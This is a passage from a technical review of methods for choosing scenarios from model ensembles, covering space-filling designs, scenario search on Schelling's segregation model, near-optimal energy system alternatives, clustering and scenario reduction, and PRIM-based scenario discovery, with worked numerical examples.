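Lin and Tang describe good coverage of a high-dimensional space with few runs as "a very ambitious, if not hopeless, undertaking". They recommend designs that fill the space well for a few variables at a time, which is much more feasible. Eighty parameters make 3,160 pairs. If an analyst divides the ranges of any pair into 100 boxes, 11,000 evenly spread runs put about 110 in each box. The analyst can use such an ensemble to see how any two assumptions interact, but it is very unlikely to include a future that arises only when ten particular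 assumptions are all in the top tenth of their ranges. Independent sampling produces that combination, on average, once in ten billion runs.

### Why even inputs give uneven outcomes

A well-spread design can still produce bunched results. Suppose a planner models the evening load from electric cars as the share of households with a car multiplied by the share of those that charge at the peak. Both shares can be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the inputs are uniform and independent, the proportion of runs with an outcome above c is

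1 − c + c × ln c

For c = 0.81 this is 0.019. About 2 percent of the runs therefore fall in the top 19 percent of the outcome range, while about 51 percent fall in the bottom 19 percent. A set of 100 random runs would have a 14 percent chance of missing the top 19 percent. If the load also depended on a third share, the proportion of runs above 0.81 would fall to 0.13 percent.

Latin hypercube sampling does little to correct this, because its proven advantage is in estimating averages. Lin and Tang cite Stein's 1987 result that, with many runs, the method removes the variation each input causes by itself from the error of the average. This variation makes up six sevenths of the variance of the product of two shares. The planner gets a much better estimate of the average load, but the expected proportion of runs above 0.81 is still 2 percent.

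Wang, Generale and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Designs for Filling Output Spaces*, describe a function with two inputs and two outcomes. It changes steeply near one corner of the input square and is fairly flat elsewhere, so about 2 percent of the inputs produce the entire upper half of the first outcome's range. When they chose the inputs for 50 runs by the minimax criterion, the outcomes clustered on one side of the outcome space and left most of it unexplored.

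Their alternative starts with a few runs, five in this example, and then adds one at a time. For each run, the program takes the part of the outcome space that is closer to that run's outcome than to any other and measures the distance from the outcome to the farthest point in that part. The largest of these distances marks the biggest gap. The program then takes the inputs of the run beside the gap and tries a new combination as far from them as possible without being closer to another run's inputs. It repeats these steps until the biggest gap falls below a threshold or the budget runs out. Since nobody knows in advance which outcomes the model can reach, the program estimates the shape of the outcome space from trial points between the existing outcomes and slightly beyond them.

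On the steep function, this method recovered most of the outcome space with 50 runs. It failed on a harder function whose outcomes vary substantially only where both inputs are below 0.04, a region that makes up 0.16 percent of the input space. Fifty random runs would have only about an 8 percent chance of including one in that region, and without one the search has almost nothing to guide it. A method that looks for gaps near known outcomes can miss an entire class of outcomes if its early runs show no sign of it.

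### The scenario search experiment

Steinmann and colleagues search for scenarios at the edge of the outcome space. *Quantifying Resilience under Deep Uncertainty* (Steinmann, 2024), a doctoral thesis that contains an earlier version of the study, divides the search into two steps. First, an optimiser looks for the runs with the highest and lowest combinations of outcomes. These runs form Pareto fronts, sets of results in which one outcome can improve only if another gets worse. Together, the fronts form an outline that Steinmann calls the Pareto hull. Second, the program rescales each outcome to run from 0 to 1, examines every group of four points on the hull, and picks the group with the largest total Euclidean distance. There is no separate search for plausible scenarios, since anything a validated model produces is assumed to be plausible.

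The test used Schelling's segregation model, in which cells of two kinds occupy a grid and move if they have too few neighbours of their own kind. The two inputs were density (the share of the grid that is occupied), from 0.05 to 0.95, and homophily (the number of similar neighbours a cell needs to stay in place), from 3 to 8. The outcomes were happiness (the share of cells with at least that many similar neighbours) and the number of patches, or separate neighbourhoods. The optimiser made 10,000 evaluations, each with ten repetitions because the starting arrangement is random.

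Steinmann compared the result with sets of four scenarios found in three other ways. The scenario matrix used the four corners of the input space. The archetypes method started with guessed outcomes, combining happiness of 0.2 or 0.8 with 10 or 100 patches, and then selected the runs closest to them. Clustering divided 3,000 Latin hypercube samples into four groups and took a representative of each. The table gives the area enclosed by each set and its ranks on the study's three criteria.

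| Method | Area enclosed, as a share of the Pareto hull | Rank on diversity | Rank on plausibility | Rank on comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario search | Over 105% | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Clustering | About 40% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Archetypes | Almost 80% | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Scenario matrix | Under 20% | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The matrix did badly because distant inputs led to similar outcomes. Three of its four scenarios had very low happiness, two of them were almost identical, and none had more than 40 patches, though the model can produce about 150. Happiness was low because, at a density of 0.05, a cell in a random arrangement has on average 0.4 neighbours out of a possible eight, so it rarely has three of its own kind. The archetypes enclosed a large area, but the model could not produce three of the four. Without the one that lay outside the hull, their share falls to about 50 percent.

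The inputs for the four scenarios found by the search form a rough square well inside the input space. A matrix with less extreme levels might therefore have performed much better. But an analyst would have had to run the model to learn which levels to use. This supports Steinmann's case for using simulation before choosing scenarios.

The figure of 105 percent is possible because the hull curves inwards in one place and the straight lines between the scenarios cut across the bend. A larger problem is that the area measure treats comprehensiveness as the range that the scenarios enclose. By that standard, scenarios at the four corners of a square cover all of it, while scenarios at the quarter positions cover only a quarter. The fill distance ranks the quarter positions higher. Enclosed area and distance between members are both higher for scenarios at the edges, so first place on diversity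 and first place on comprehensiveness largely reflect the same success. The enclosed area also includes the unreachable areas between the six bands where the model's outcomes lie.

Steinmann suggests that the mismatch between input distance and outcome distance holds for many complex systems, perhaps all. One small model with two inputs cannot establish that, though the product of two shares and the steep function of Wang and colleagues also support it. For the search, someone also has to choose which outcomes matter and how many scenarios to use. Steinmann chose four, partly for convenience in the comparison and partly because people seem to hold about that many alternatives in working memory.

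*Polyscene* determines the number of scenarios through the search, so the analyst doesn't have to choose it. It treats each scenario as a plan with a cost and looks for the largest set of plans that differ in their driving forces and stay within a budget. The solution contains one scenario for each outcome reachable within the budget. In an example from Shell, a budget of 3 gives two scenarios, one of continuity and one of disruption. The size of the set therefore depends on the choice of budget and of what counts as a separate outcome.

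### Different energy systems at nearly the same cost

Energy planners often use models that find the cheapest system able to meet demand. A single cheapest plan says nothing about systems that cost slightly more but might face less public opposition. Modelling to generate alternatives looks for these. Le Blansch, in *Generating Evenly Distributed Near-Optimal Investment Alternatives for Large-Scale Power Systems*, describes the usual condition for a plan x to qualify:

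cost of x ≤ (1 + ε) × lowest possible cost

The analyst chooses the slack ε. The oldest procedure, hop-skip-jump, then minimises the use of whatever appeared in earlier plans. Suppose a country needs 100 units of electricity and can buy wind at 1.00 per unit, solar at 1.04 and nuclear at 1.20. The cheapest plan is all wind and costs 100. With a slack of 4 percent, minimising wind gives an all-solar plan that costs 104. Minimising wind and solar together then gives 80 units of wind and 20 of nuclear, which also costs 104.

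An even mix of wind and solar would cost 102 and also qualify, but the procedure doesn't find it. Le Blansch explains that in a linear model the acceptable plans form a solid with flat sides, and minimising a weighted sum of the variables leads to a point on its surface, whatever the weights. The procedure therefore misses plans in the interior, which may be the compromises that people with different preferences could accept.

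A method named Modelling All Alternatives approximates the surface and then samples evenly from the interior. In one comparison, it required solving the model 244 times, while a weighted-sum method required 12. To keep the calculation manageable, it samples the total capacity of each technology rather than the capacity at each location. Many different plans can have the same totals, so sampling the totals evenly does not guarantee an even sample of plans.

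Le Blansch proposes a genetic algorithm, which maintains a population of plans, combines and randomly alters them, and selects which to keep. It scores how evenly the whole population covers the acceptable plans, whereas ordinary genetic algorithms score each member separately. It uses the energy model only to work out how each proposed system would operate and what it would cost.

Le Blansch had to choose a diversity measure before building the algorithm, and tested candidates on artificial populations in a unit square. Some populations cover the square evenly, while others are concentrated in one part or biased towards the border. A suitable measure should rank them in the expected order. This is a sensible check for any diversity score, because it needs no energy model and shows which distributions score highly before anyone relies on the results.

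Le Blansch reports promising output quality for a computing effort similar to that of existing methods, and applied the algorithm to a model of the European power system. The thesis also identifies a bias towards the border when there are many investment variables. Some of this bias follows from geometry. In a space of ten variables that each range from 0 to 1, about 89 percent of the volume lies within 0.1 of the edge on at least one variable, so most points chosen uniformly at random fall near the border.

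### What 11,000 German power systems add

Frey and colleagues explored many energy systems by varying the assumptions and minimising cost each time. They took the ranges for their 80 parameters from a literature review and tested five modelling choices, including the shape of the sampling distribution, the detail of the power grid and the number of weather years. They judged each system on seven indicators, among them cost, greenhouse gas emissions, land use and the largest shortfall in supply.

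The sampling distribution had a large effect. Average electricity demand was 716 terawatt-hours with uniform sampling and 636 with a truncated normal distribution, which made high demand less likely. System costs were also about 25 percent lower with the truncated normal distribution. An analyst who spreads runs evenly to avoid judging probabilities still affects every average from the ensemble. This matters less if the aim is only to find out which systems are possible.

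Weather affected the results most. Systems designed using only 2018, a sunny year, might be too small for worse years, and all seven indicators changed when the researchers sampled from 24 years instead. Adding grid detail had much less effect, except on system cost, even though 1,300 runs at the highest resolution would take 13.7 million core hours, about 150 times as many as at the lowest. Varying an assumption that modellers normally hold fixed can therefore be a better use of computing time than adding grid detail.

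Frey and colleagues estimated how many runs an ensemble needs by drawing random samples from a set of 3,000 and comparing the sample averages with the average of the full set. For most indicators, samples of 100 runs came within 5 percent of the full-set average. Land use required about 400 runs, and the largest supply shortfall required about 1,000 because a few scenarios had very severe shortfalls. The samples came from the same 3,000 runs used as the benchmark, which makes large samples look more accurate than they would against a new set of runs. These estimates are for averages, and a planner looking for the rare severe shortfalls may need many more runs.

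The study found that systems with close to the lowest cost differed widely on the other indicators, in line with the premise of modelling to generate alternatives. However, each system was the cheapest under its own assumptions about demand, prices and weather. Two systems that cost the same may be based on different conditions, so a planner cannot choose between them as they could between plans that meet the same demand at the same prices.

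All these methods explore only what a model can produce. In Schelling's model, no search can find segregation caused by rents, because the model has no rents. Le Blansch's algorithm can return only plans that satisfy the constraints of the energy model. None of the German scenarios has a 100 percent renewable power supply, though Frey and colleagues acknowledge that more ambitious scenarios exist elsewhere. They did not vary policy and modelled only the power sector. Further runs with the same settings could therefore fill gaps between existing results, but they would not show what a different policy or a link to heating and transport would make possible.

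## Grouping a large ensemble and keeping one scenario from each group

An analyst who has run a model thousands of times still has to choose a handful of results to present. A common approach is cluster analysis, in which a program sorts the ensemble into groups of similar runs and the analyst keeps one run from each. This works well for showing the main types of future in an ensemble but less well for showing its full range, because the run that best represents a group is rarely near the edge of the ensemble.

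### How k-means forms groups

In k-means clustering, the analyst first fixes the number of groups, k. The program places k points, called centroids, among the runs and then repeats two steps. It assigns each run to the nearest centroid, and it moves each centroid to the average of the runs assigned to it. It stops when no run changes group. The aim is to make this total as small as possible:

total = sum over all runs of (distance from the run to its group's centroid)²

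Suppose six runs have outcomes of 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10, and two centroids start at 1 and 2. The runs at 0 and 1 join the first centroid and the other four join the second, so the centroids move to 0.5 and 7.25. The run at 2 is now closer to the first centroid and switches. The centroids settle at 1 and 9, and the squared distances from the runs to their centroids add up to 4.

A poor choice of starting centroids can leave the program stuck on a bad grouping. For example, with four runs at (0, 0), (0, 1), (4, 0) and (4, 1), the best two groups are the left pair and the right pair, with a total of 1. But if the centroids start at the two left-hand runs, the program groups the bottom pair and the top pair, and stops with a total of 16. Analysts therefore try many starts and keep the result with the lowest total. *Understanding Extreme Precipitation Changes through Unsupervised Machine Learning*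 (2022) uses ten starts. *Transferability of climate simulation uncertainty to hydrological impacts* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses 10,000 to group 50 climate simulations.

### Why analysts prefer a real run to an average

A centroid is an average of runs, and it may not be a result the model can produce. In the grid planner's model of electric cars, the evening load is the product of two shares. A run with shares of 0.2 and 0.8 and a run with shares of 0.8 and 0.2 both give a load of 0.16. Their average has both shares at 0.5 and a load of 0.16, but the model gives a load of 0.25 for those shares, so a scenario built from the average would contradict the model.

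The simplest remedy is to keep the real run closest to the centroid, as Wang, Chen and colleagues did. K-medoids clustering instead represents each group by its medoid, the member with the smallest total distance to the others. In a group with outcomes 0, 1, 2, 3 and 14, the average is 4 and the run nearest to it is 3. The medoid is 2, because the outlier of 14 affects it less than it affects the average. *Bridging the climate to energy data gap* (2026) sets out a k-medoids procedure for choosing representative weather years for energy studies. It describes each year by the mean and standard deviation of every production and demand variable, separately for the winter and summer halves.

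Sometimes a group's average, or centroid, cannot be calculated. For this reason, *Sunflower phenotype optimization under climatic uncertainties using crop models* (2015) used a variant of k-means that needs only a table of dissimilarities between climate series, and kept one real series from each group.

### Hierarchical clustering and the number of groups

Hierarchical clustering does not require the analyst to fix the number of groups in advance. Each run begins as its own group, and the program repeatedly merges the two closest groups until only one is left. The analyst must define the distance between groups, for example as the distance between their nearest members. With this rule, the first four merges of the six outcomes above happen at a distance of 1 and the last at 6. Stopping before that jump leaves two groups. The rule can also put distant runs in the same group by linking them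 through the runs between them. If the outcomes were the whole numbers from 0 to 10, every merge would happen at a distance of 1, and no jump would show where to stop.

The groups are nested, so adding a third group splits one of the first two and leaves the other unchanged. K-means groups are not necessarily nested, but their centroids can be saved and used to classify new runs. *Understanding Extreme Precipitation Changes* gives this reuse as a reason for preferring k-means, since the study compares the same groups across different climates.

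To choose k for k-means, analysts often plot the total squared distance against the number of groups and look for the "elbow", the point after which more groups bring little improvement. For the six outcomes, the total is 100 with one group, 4 with two and 2.5 with three, so the elbow is at two. The silhouette score is another guide. For each run it is

silhouette = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

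where a is the run's average distance to the rest of its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. Scores near 1 indicate a clear grouping, and a negative score suggests that the run belongs elsewhere. For the run at 0, a is 1.5 and b is 9, which gives 0.83. The average over all six runs is also 0.83 with two groups, and it falls to 0.49 with three.

A fairly high silhouette score does not prove that separate groups exist. The whole numbers from 0 to 9, split into 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, score 0.56 even though they are evenly spaced. Neither method accounts for how many scenarios readers need, and an ensemble with two clear groups may still contain five futures worth planning for.

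### Clustering whole paths

Analysts often compare runs by their values in a final year such as 2050. In *Behavior-based scenario discovery using time series clustering*, Steinmann, Auping and Kwakkel (2020) argue that reducing a run to one value can hide changes that matter for a decision. An electricity price that spikes and recovers may end at the same level as one that never moved. They propose clustering runs by their whole paths over time, then finding the model inputs that lead to each type of path.

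Measuring the distance between paths year by year can also exaggerate small differences in timing. For example, the paths 0, 0, 5, 0, 0 and 0, 5, 0, 0, 0 have the same spike one year apart, but their yearly differences add up to 10. The first path's distance from a flat line at 1 is only 8, so it counts as more similar to the flat line than to the other path with a spike. Dynamic time warping stretches and compresses the time axis to align the paths before measuring the distance, which makes the distance between the two paths with spikes zero. This is unhelpful if timing matters, for example if a planner could handle a price spike in 2040 but not in 2030.

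In 2024, Steinmann and colleagues extended the approach to two outcomes at once, using a model of a fictional protest movement. They ran it 1,000 times with Latin hypercube sampling and recorded the number of protests and the number of experienced protesters. After putting both on a common scale, they used k-means with dynamic time warping to form five groups. In one group, protests surged, died away and returned, while in another a committed core sustained a small, steady number of protests. The groups contained 70 to 351 runs, but these sizes depend on how the researchers sampled the inputs, so they are not estimates of how likely each pattern is.

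The researchers chose five groups mostly for practical reasons. They based the choice on the later steps of the analysis and cited advice to use four to six scenarios, because readers may interpret three as low, middle and high. The groups were easier to separate by their behaviour than by their inputs. When the researchers looked for a range of inputs that would predict each group, 321 of the 1,000 runs fell outside all five ranges. Those runs behaved like others in their groups, but their inputs were hard to distinguish from those of runs in other groups.

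### What clustering loses at the edges

If an ensemble has six runs with outcomes of 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10, k-means with two groups represents it by 1 and 9, which span only 80 percent of its range. A farthest-point rule that starts at 0 picks 10 next, which covers the full range. Each later pick is the run farthest from its nearest chosen run. But the two extremes represent the ensemble less well than the centroids do. The run at 2 is 2 away from the nearest extreme, whereas no run is more than 1 away from its nearest centroid. The total squared distance from each run to its nearest representative also rises from 4 to 10.

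Cannon (2015), in *Selecting GCM Scenarios that Span the Range of Changes in a Multimodel Ensemble*, measured this loss of range in climate models. Researchers who study floods or crops often cannot use every available climate simulation. Cannon calculated changes in 27 indices of climate extremes between 1986–2005 and 2081–2100, using a large ensemble from an earlier round of the international model comparison. For 21 regions of the world, he counted how many simulations k-means and a range-spanning method each needed to cover the changes spanned by at least 90 percent of the ensemble. The range-spanning method needed 40 percent fewer on average.

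Cannon attributes the problem with k-means to its bias towards crowded regions, which makes it select simulations near the centre. The range-spanning method also ranks the simulations it selects, so a team with capacity for only five uses the first five of another team's ten, whereas a simulation that k-means selects for five groups may be missing when it forms six.

The comparison measures success by range, which only one of the two methods is designed to preserve. Wang, Chen and colleagues ran a more independent test, using variables that neither method had used for selection. They selected from 50 simulations using 31 temperature and precipitation variables, then ran a hydrological model and checked how much of the ensemble's spread in 17 river-flow variables the selected simulations covered. The range-spanning method, known as KKZ after its inventors Katsavounidis, Kuo and Zhang, again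 performed better than k-means, and its first ten simulations covered over 85 percent of the spread. The test used only two watersheds.

### Contrasting pathways to 1.5 °C

In *An exploration and evaluation framework for climate change mitigation scenarios*, Beath, Mittal and colleagues (2025) used clustering to choose contrasting ways of limiting warming to 1.5 °C. They scored each scenario relative to the others, from 0 to 1, on seven dimensions of feasibility (whether it could happen) and desirability (whether people would want it). A higher score means a greater challenge.

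| Dimension | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Environmental sustainability | Less favourable change in natural forest cover; more than 100 exajoules of bioenergy in any year |
| Economic feasibility | Higher energy supply investment as a share of GDP, compared with 2001–2023 |
| Mineral resources | Greater use of nine materials in wind and solar power, where it exceeds historical levels |
| Interregional fairness | More income inequality between regions; more of the mitigation effort in the Global South |
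| Societal resilience | Less varied energy sources; higher energy demand, inequality between countries and electricity prices |
| Near-term robustness | More of the carbon budget used by 2030; less varied low-carbon energy; longer-lived infrastructure; more carbon removal by 2050 |
| Societal transition rate | Faster falls in energy demand, faster electrification and faster changes in diet |

The scenarios came from the database behind the latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). It contains 230 scenarios with a better than even chance of keeping warming below 1.5 °C at the end of the century, including some in which warming temporarily exceeds that level. Only 102 of these reported all 22 required variables for each of ten world regions, so more than half were excluded for missing data before the clustering began.

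Beath and colleagues used the elbow method to choose four groups and kept the scenario closest to each centroid. The first has high energy demand and a very large expansion of renewables, with low near-term risk. The second has more moderate demand and relies partly on fossil fuels with carbon capture. It removes about 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2050, which contributes to its high environmental score. The third combines high demand with an even larger role for renewables later in the century, and scores badly on fairness. The fourth has low challenges on most dimensions and removes only 4.5 billion tonnes a year by 2050, though it reaches 12 billion by 2100.

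The clustering used only the dimension scores, so these differences in energy and carbon removal suggest that it found real contrasts. Some of the contrasts may still come from how the researchers built the scores. Bioenergy counts for half of the environmental dimension and has only two values, so scenarios that peak at 99 and 101 exajoules get very different scores. Most scenarios need a smaller share of GDP for energy investment than in the past. Rescaling the economic feasibility scores to a range of 0 to 1 still spreads those scenarios out, even if a government would find most of them affordable.

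Beath and colleagues also looked for gaps by counting, for each pair of dimensions, the scenarios that scored in the lowest 20 percent on both. Many scenarios scored low on both environmental and resilience challenges, but many other pairs had no such scenarios, including fairness and resilience challenges. If those two dimensions were unrelated and a fifth of the scenarios scored low on each, about four of the 102 would score low on both, so the gap is unlikely to be an accident of a small sample. Modellers may never have tried the combination, or their models may be unable to produce it. Beath and colleagues say that their method cannot distinguish between these explanations.

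The IPCC used expert judgment to choose the illustrative pathways in its 2018 special report on 1.5 °C and its latest assessment of mitigation. According to Beath and colleagues, it chose them to highlight different strategies, including low demand, sustainability, and high use of resources and energy. Other researchers can repeat a clustering exercise and change its weights, which is difficult with a panel's judgment. But experts can include an unusual strategy because it is worth discussing. Energy demand rises in the second half of the century in all four of the clustered pathways, so none represents lasting low demand. The 102 scenarios may include few pathways of that kind, or k-means may have put them in larger groups. Either way, the experts' selection would be more useful to a reader interested in low demand.

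### Scenario reduction in power planning

Power planners often reduce an ensemble for a different purpose, which is to find the investment or operating plan with the lowest expected cost. They may have thousands of equally likely paths for demand or prices. Solving the problem for every path takes too long, so they keep a few and give each a probability. Ziel (2020), in *The energy distance for ensemble and scenario reduction*, calls this scenario reduction. The small weighted set should be as close as possible to the original probability distribution.

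Most of this literature measures closeness by Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Energy distance is an alternative:

energy distance = E|X − Y| − ½ E|X − X′| − ½ E|Y − Y′|

X is a random draw from the reduced set, and Y is a random draw from the original set. X′ and Y′ are second, independent draws from the same two sets, and E means the average over all draws. The table shows both distances for the six outcomes when they are reduced to two scenarios with a probability of one half each.

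| Scenarios kept | Wasserstein distance | Energy distance | Standard deviation (4.08 in the original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 9 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 4 |
| 0 and 10 | 1 | 0.28 | 5 |

Keeping 1 and 9 scores better on both distances, because keeping the extremes would exaggerate the variation. This is sensible for calculating an expected cost, but it is a poor way to find out whether the grid survives a rare event. With the usual Wasserstein method, removing a path adds its probability multiplied by its distance from the nearest path kept to the total distance. Dropping a 1 percent chance of an outcome 100 units away therefore adds the same amount as moving half of the probability by 2 units.

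Ziel argues that energy distance preserves the shape of the paths better than Wasserstein distance. In an example with four paths, three rise over time and one falls, and three of the four zigzag with peaks at even time steps. The Wasserstein method keeps the one path with peaks at odd steps and gives it a weight of 75 percent, so the average also peaks at odd steps. Energy distance keeps a more typical rising path instead. When Ziel reduced 365 daily profiles of German electricity demand to sets of up to 100, energy distance also reproduced the averages and standard deviations better. Neither distance was clearly better at reproducing the 10th and 90th percentiles, which matter more for studying extremes. Ziel did not test whether either method led to better planning decisions.

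Power researchers sometimes select scenarios to keep coverage of a system's operating envelope, the range of conditions in which it runs, rather than to preserve a distribution. Sun, Li and colleagues (2021) designed a sampling method for this in *Smart sampling for reduced and representative power system scenario selection* and demonstrated it on a model of the Texas grid with 2,000 connection points.

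### Changing the variables, the scale or the ensemble

Changing a variable's units can change the groups, even though the futures themselves stay the same. In the example with runs at (0, 0), (0, 1), (4, 0) and (4, 1), suppose the second variable is emissions in billions of tonnes. If emissions are measured in hundreds of millions of tonnes instead, the 1 becomes 10, and the best grouping switches from left and right to top and bottom. Rescaling both variables to run from 0 to 1 turns the rectangle into a square, for which the two groupings are equally good.

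The choice of variables can matter just as much. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that temperature variables were important for selecting simulations for a snow-fed watershed in Quebec, but less so for a rain-fed one in southern China. They describe an earlier study by Chen's group that selected simulations using only annual mean temperature and precipitation. The selected simulations covered those two variables well but gave only limited coverage of the effects on rivers.

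Some selections change little when the variables are weighted differently. Murdock, Cannon and Sobie (2013), in *Statistical downscaling of future climate projections*, used KKZ to choose 12 climate simulations for Canada and got similar results whether they weighted every variable equally or reduced the combined weight of the 27 extremes indices. The order of the simulations changed much more from region to region. One simulation came second for Alaska and last for western North America, so a user who took only the first five would include it for Alaska but miss it for western North America.

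The composition of the ensemble affects the two methods differently. Adding ten more runs with an outcome of 2 to the six-outcome example moves the lower centroid from 1 to 1.77, while the farthest-point rule still picks 0 and 10. Climate databases contain many near-copies because some teams submit far more scenarios than others. Of Beath and colleagues' 102 scenarios, 49 came from the REMIND family of models and six from the WITCH family. Two of the four selected pathways came from REMIND and none from WITCH. When three models ran the same scenario, their scores differed considerably, so the groups may partly reflect differences between models.

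A single outlier can disrupt both methods. If we add a run at 30, k-means puts the original six runs in one group, with a centroid at 5, and the new run in another. The farthest-point rule picks 0 and 30. If the run at 30 is a modelling error, one of the two scenarios that each method keeps is useless.

Analysts can test stability by repeating the clustering with different settings and recording which runs stay together. *Investigation of regional variations in CO2 growth rates* (2026) uses a strict version of this test to separate map cells that always fall in the same group from those whose classification is less certain. With three groups, the six outcomes can be grouped in four equally good ways, and no two outcomes are together in all four. With two groups, there is one best grouping, and removing any single run does not change how the rest are grouped.

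Such tests cannot detect what an analyst removed before the clustering. Murdock and colleagues first dropped the seven of 26 models that were worst at reproducing past climate extremes. Those seven also had unusual projections, and fewer than 1 percent of all possible groups of seven were farther from the centre of the ensemble. They concluded that the screening had probably narrowed the range of projected change. A range-spanning method applied afterwards could cover only the range of the remaining 19 models.

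## Choosing scenarios that make a policy fail

Scenario discovery starts from a decision, unlike clustering, which groups runs by similarity whether or not their differences matter to the decision. The analyst chooses a proposed policy, models it under many conditions, marks the runs in which the policy misses its goals, and looks for a short rule that describes the conditions those runs share. This rule is the scenario. Researchers at RAND developed the method in the 2000s, and *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios* (Groves and Lempert, 2007) applied an early version to water management in California.

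Lempert (2012), in *Scenarios that illuminate vulnerabilities and robust responses*, argues for starting with a policy and then looking for the conditions that would make it fail. Analysts more often begin with projections of the climate or the economy and then rank policies against them. Lempert accepts that the usual order works well when the parties agree on the problem and the evidence. But people who disagree about how likely a drought is may still agree that a particular water plan would fail in one, and they can then discuss what to do about it.

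### How PRIM shrinks a box

Suppose the grid planner tests an investment plan in 1,000 runs spread evenly over ten uncertain inputs, and the plan misses its goals in 200 of them. Analysts usually use the patient rule induction method (PRIM) to find a rule that describes those 200 failures.

PRIM starts with a box that contains every run, so 20 percent of the runs in it are failures. The program then tests cutting a thin slice from either end of each variable's range. With slices of 5 percent, each possible first cut removes 50 of the 1,000 runs. If the 50 runs with the lowest demand growth include no failures, removing them raises the share of failures to 200 out of 950, or 21.1 percent. If the 50 runs with the highest growth include 25 failures, removing them lowers the share to 18.4 percent. The program makes whichever cut raises the share most, then repeats the test on the remaining runs.

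The method is patient in the sense that each cut is small. Shrinking the box from 1,000 runs to 180 takes about 33 cuts. Suppose the planner stops there, with a box in which demand growth is above 55 percent and the gas price is in the top 40 percent of its range. The box contains 180 runs, and 150 of them are failures. Two measures describe how well the rule works:

recall = failures in the box / all failures = 150 / 200 = 75%

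precision = failures in the box / all runs in the box = 150 / 180 = 83%

A third measure is the number of restricted variables, which is two here. It stands in for how easily people can understand the rule.

Some early cuts may turn out to have removed too much once the program has trimmed other variables. PRIM therefore finishes with a pasting step, in which it tries adding slices back. If a slice of ten runs contains nine failures, adding it raises recall to 79.5 percent and precision to 83.7 percent.

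The scenario discovery literature calls recall "coverage" and precision "density". This use of "coverage" can be confused with coverage of a variable space. The planner's box takes up 18 percent of the input space, and its recall is the share of known failures that fall inside it. Recall doesn't measure how thoroughly the planner has explored the rest of the space. Precision depends on how the planner sampled the inputs, so 83 percent would be the chance of failure inside the box only if every combination of inputs in it were equally likely.

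### Trading recall against precision

A rule with more restrictions usually has higher precision and lower recall. Lempert gives an example from a study of research spending on low-carbon energy in the United States. An integrated assessment model estimated the cost of limiting greenhouse gas concentrations to 550 parts per million. Nuclear power had three possible levels of cost and performance, and each of seven other groups of technologies had two, which makes 384 combinations. A run counted as a failure if the fall in consumption exceeded a threshold.

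PRIM produced three rules. The recall and precision figures below come from Lempert. The counts follow from those figures because each restriction on a two-level variable halves the number of runs.

| Technologies that make too little progress | Runs in the box | Failures in the box | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon capture and storage | 192 | 77 | 100% | 40% |
| Carbon capture and transport | 96 | 62 | 81% | 65% |
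| Carbon capture, transport and buildings | 48 | 45 | 58% | 94% |

Every high-cost run has slow progress in carbon capture, so the one-variable rule misses none of them, but most of the runs it includes are affordable. Almost all the runs that fit the three-variable rule are high-cost, but the rule misses 32 of the 77 high-cost runs. In 17 of those 32, building technology improves and the cost is still too high. A government that wanted an early warning would probably prefer the one-variable rule, while one that wanted a demanding test for its research programme might prefer the three-variable rule. Lempert uses the two-variable rule as the scenario.

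All three rules depend on the cost threshold, since a lower threshold would have marked more runs as failures. The study also varied only technology, leaving out economic and political uncertainties, and did not involve federal decision makers.

### When the failures do not form a box

PRIM restricts one variable at a time, so its boxes have sides parallel to the axes. Many failure regions don't have that shape. If the grid fails whenever demand grows faster than capacity, the boundary between success and failure is diagonal, and a box must either include many successes or leave out many failures.

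Researchers at Delft tested how much this matters in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026). They compared PRIM with two methods that build decision trees. CART repeatedly splits the data in two, using one variable for each split. HHCART(D) can also split at an angle, using a weighted sum of variables. The researchers drew shapes in a two-variable space, sampled 10,000 points and treated those inside a shape as the cases of interest. They also relabelled some points just outside the edge, because real models rarely have sharp boundaries.

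| Shape | Method | Regions in the rule | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle tilted by 45 degrees | PRIM | 1 | 79% | 80% |
| Rectangle tilted by 45 degrees | CART | 3 | 70% | 86% |
| Rectangle tilted by 45 degrees | HHCART(D) | 2 | 80% | 84% |
| Barbell | PRIM | 2 | 68% | 93% |
| Barbell | CART | 4 | 77% | 90% |
| Barbell | HHCART(D) | 1 | 88% | 79% |

Ter Horst and colleagues concluded that HHCART(D) did not outperform the older methods and that PRIM still appears to be the algorithm of choice. This conclusion rests more on simplicity than on accuracy. HHCART(D) has the highest harmonic mean of recall and precision on both shapes, at 0.82 and 0.83, and PRIM has the lowest on the barbell, at 0.79. But the single region that HHCART(D) found for the barbell requires four inequalities, each combining both variables, which would be hard to explain. PRIM's two boxes are easy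 to explain, though they leave out the bar that joins the two ends. If the barbell were a map of policy failures, scenarios based on PRIM's boxes would not represent the failures in the bar.

The test was also small, with two shapes of two variables each, and the researchers picked the PRIM boxes by hand from the sequence of possible boxes. Their proposed procedure includes a harder stage with up to 30 variables, most of them irrelevant, but they stopped before it because HHCART(D) had shown no clear advantage on the simple shapes. The results therefore provide little evidence about which method best picks out a few important variables from many, which is the task in most policy models.

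Another way to handle a diagonal boundary is to rotate the input space, so that the program can cut along combinations of the original variables. In two experiments reported in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (2015), users liked the gain in accuracy and simplicity from rotation, but mainly when the combined inputs were conceptually similar. Sometimes a familiar ratio can capture a diagonal boundary instead. Lempert describes an Israeli study of natural gas strategies in which the cost of liquefied gas imports relative to domestic deep-water gas explained most of the variation in how the strategies performed. Policy makers can discuss a ratio of two costs much more easily than a weighted sum of unrelated variables such as rainfall and interest rates.

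The 2015 study also interviewed experts about scenarios from both traditions. The experts found the qualitative scenarios easier to understand and most useful for scoping a problem, but thought the quantitative ones contained more relevant information.

### What a vulnerability set leaves out

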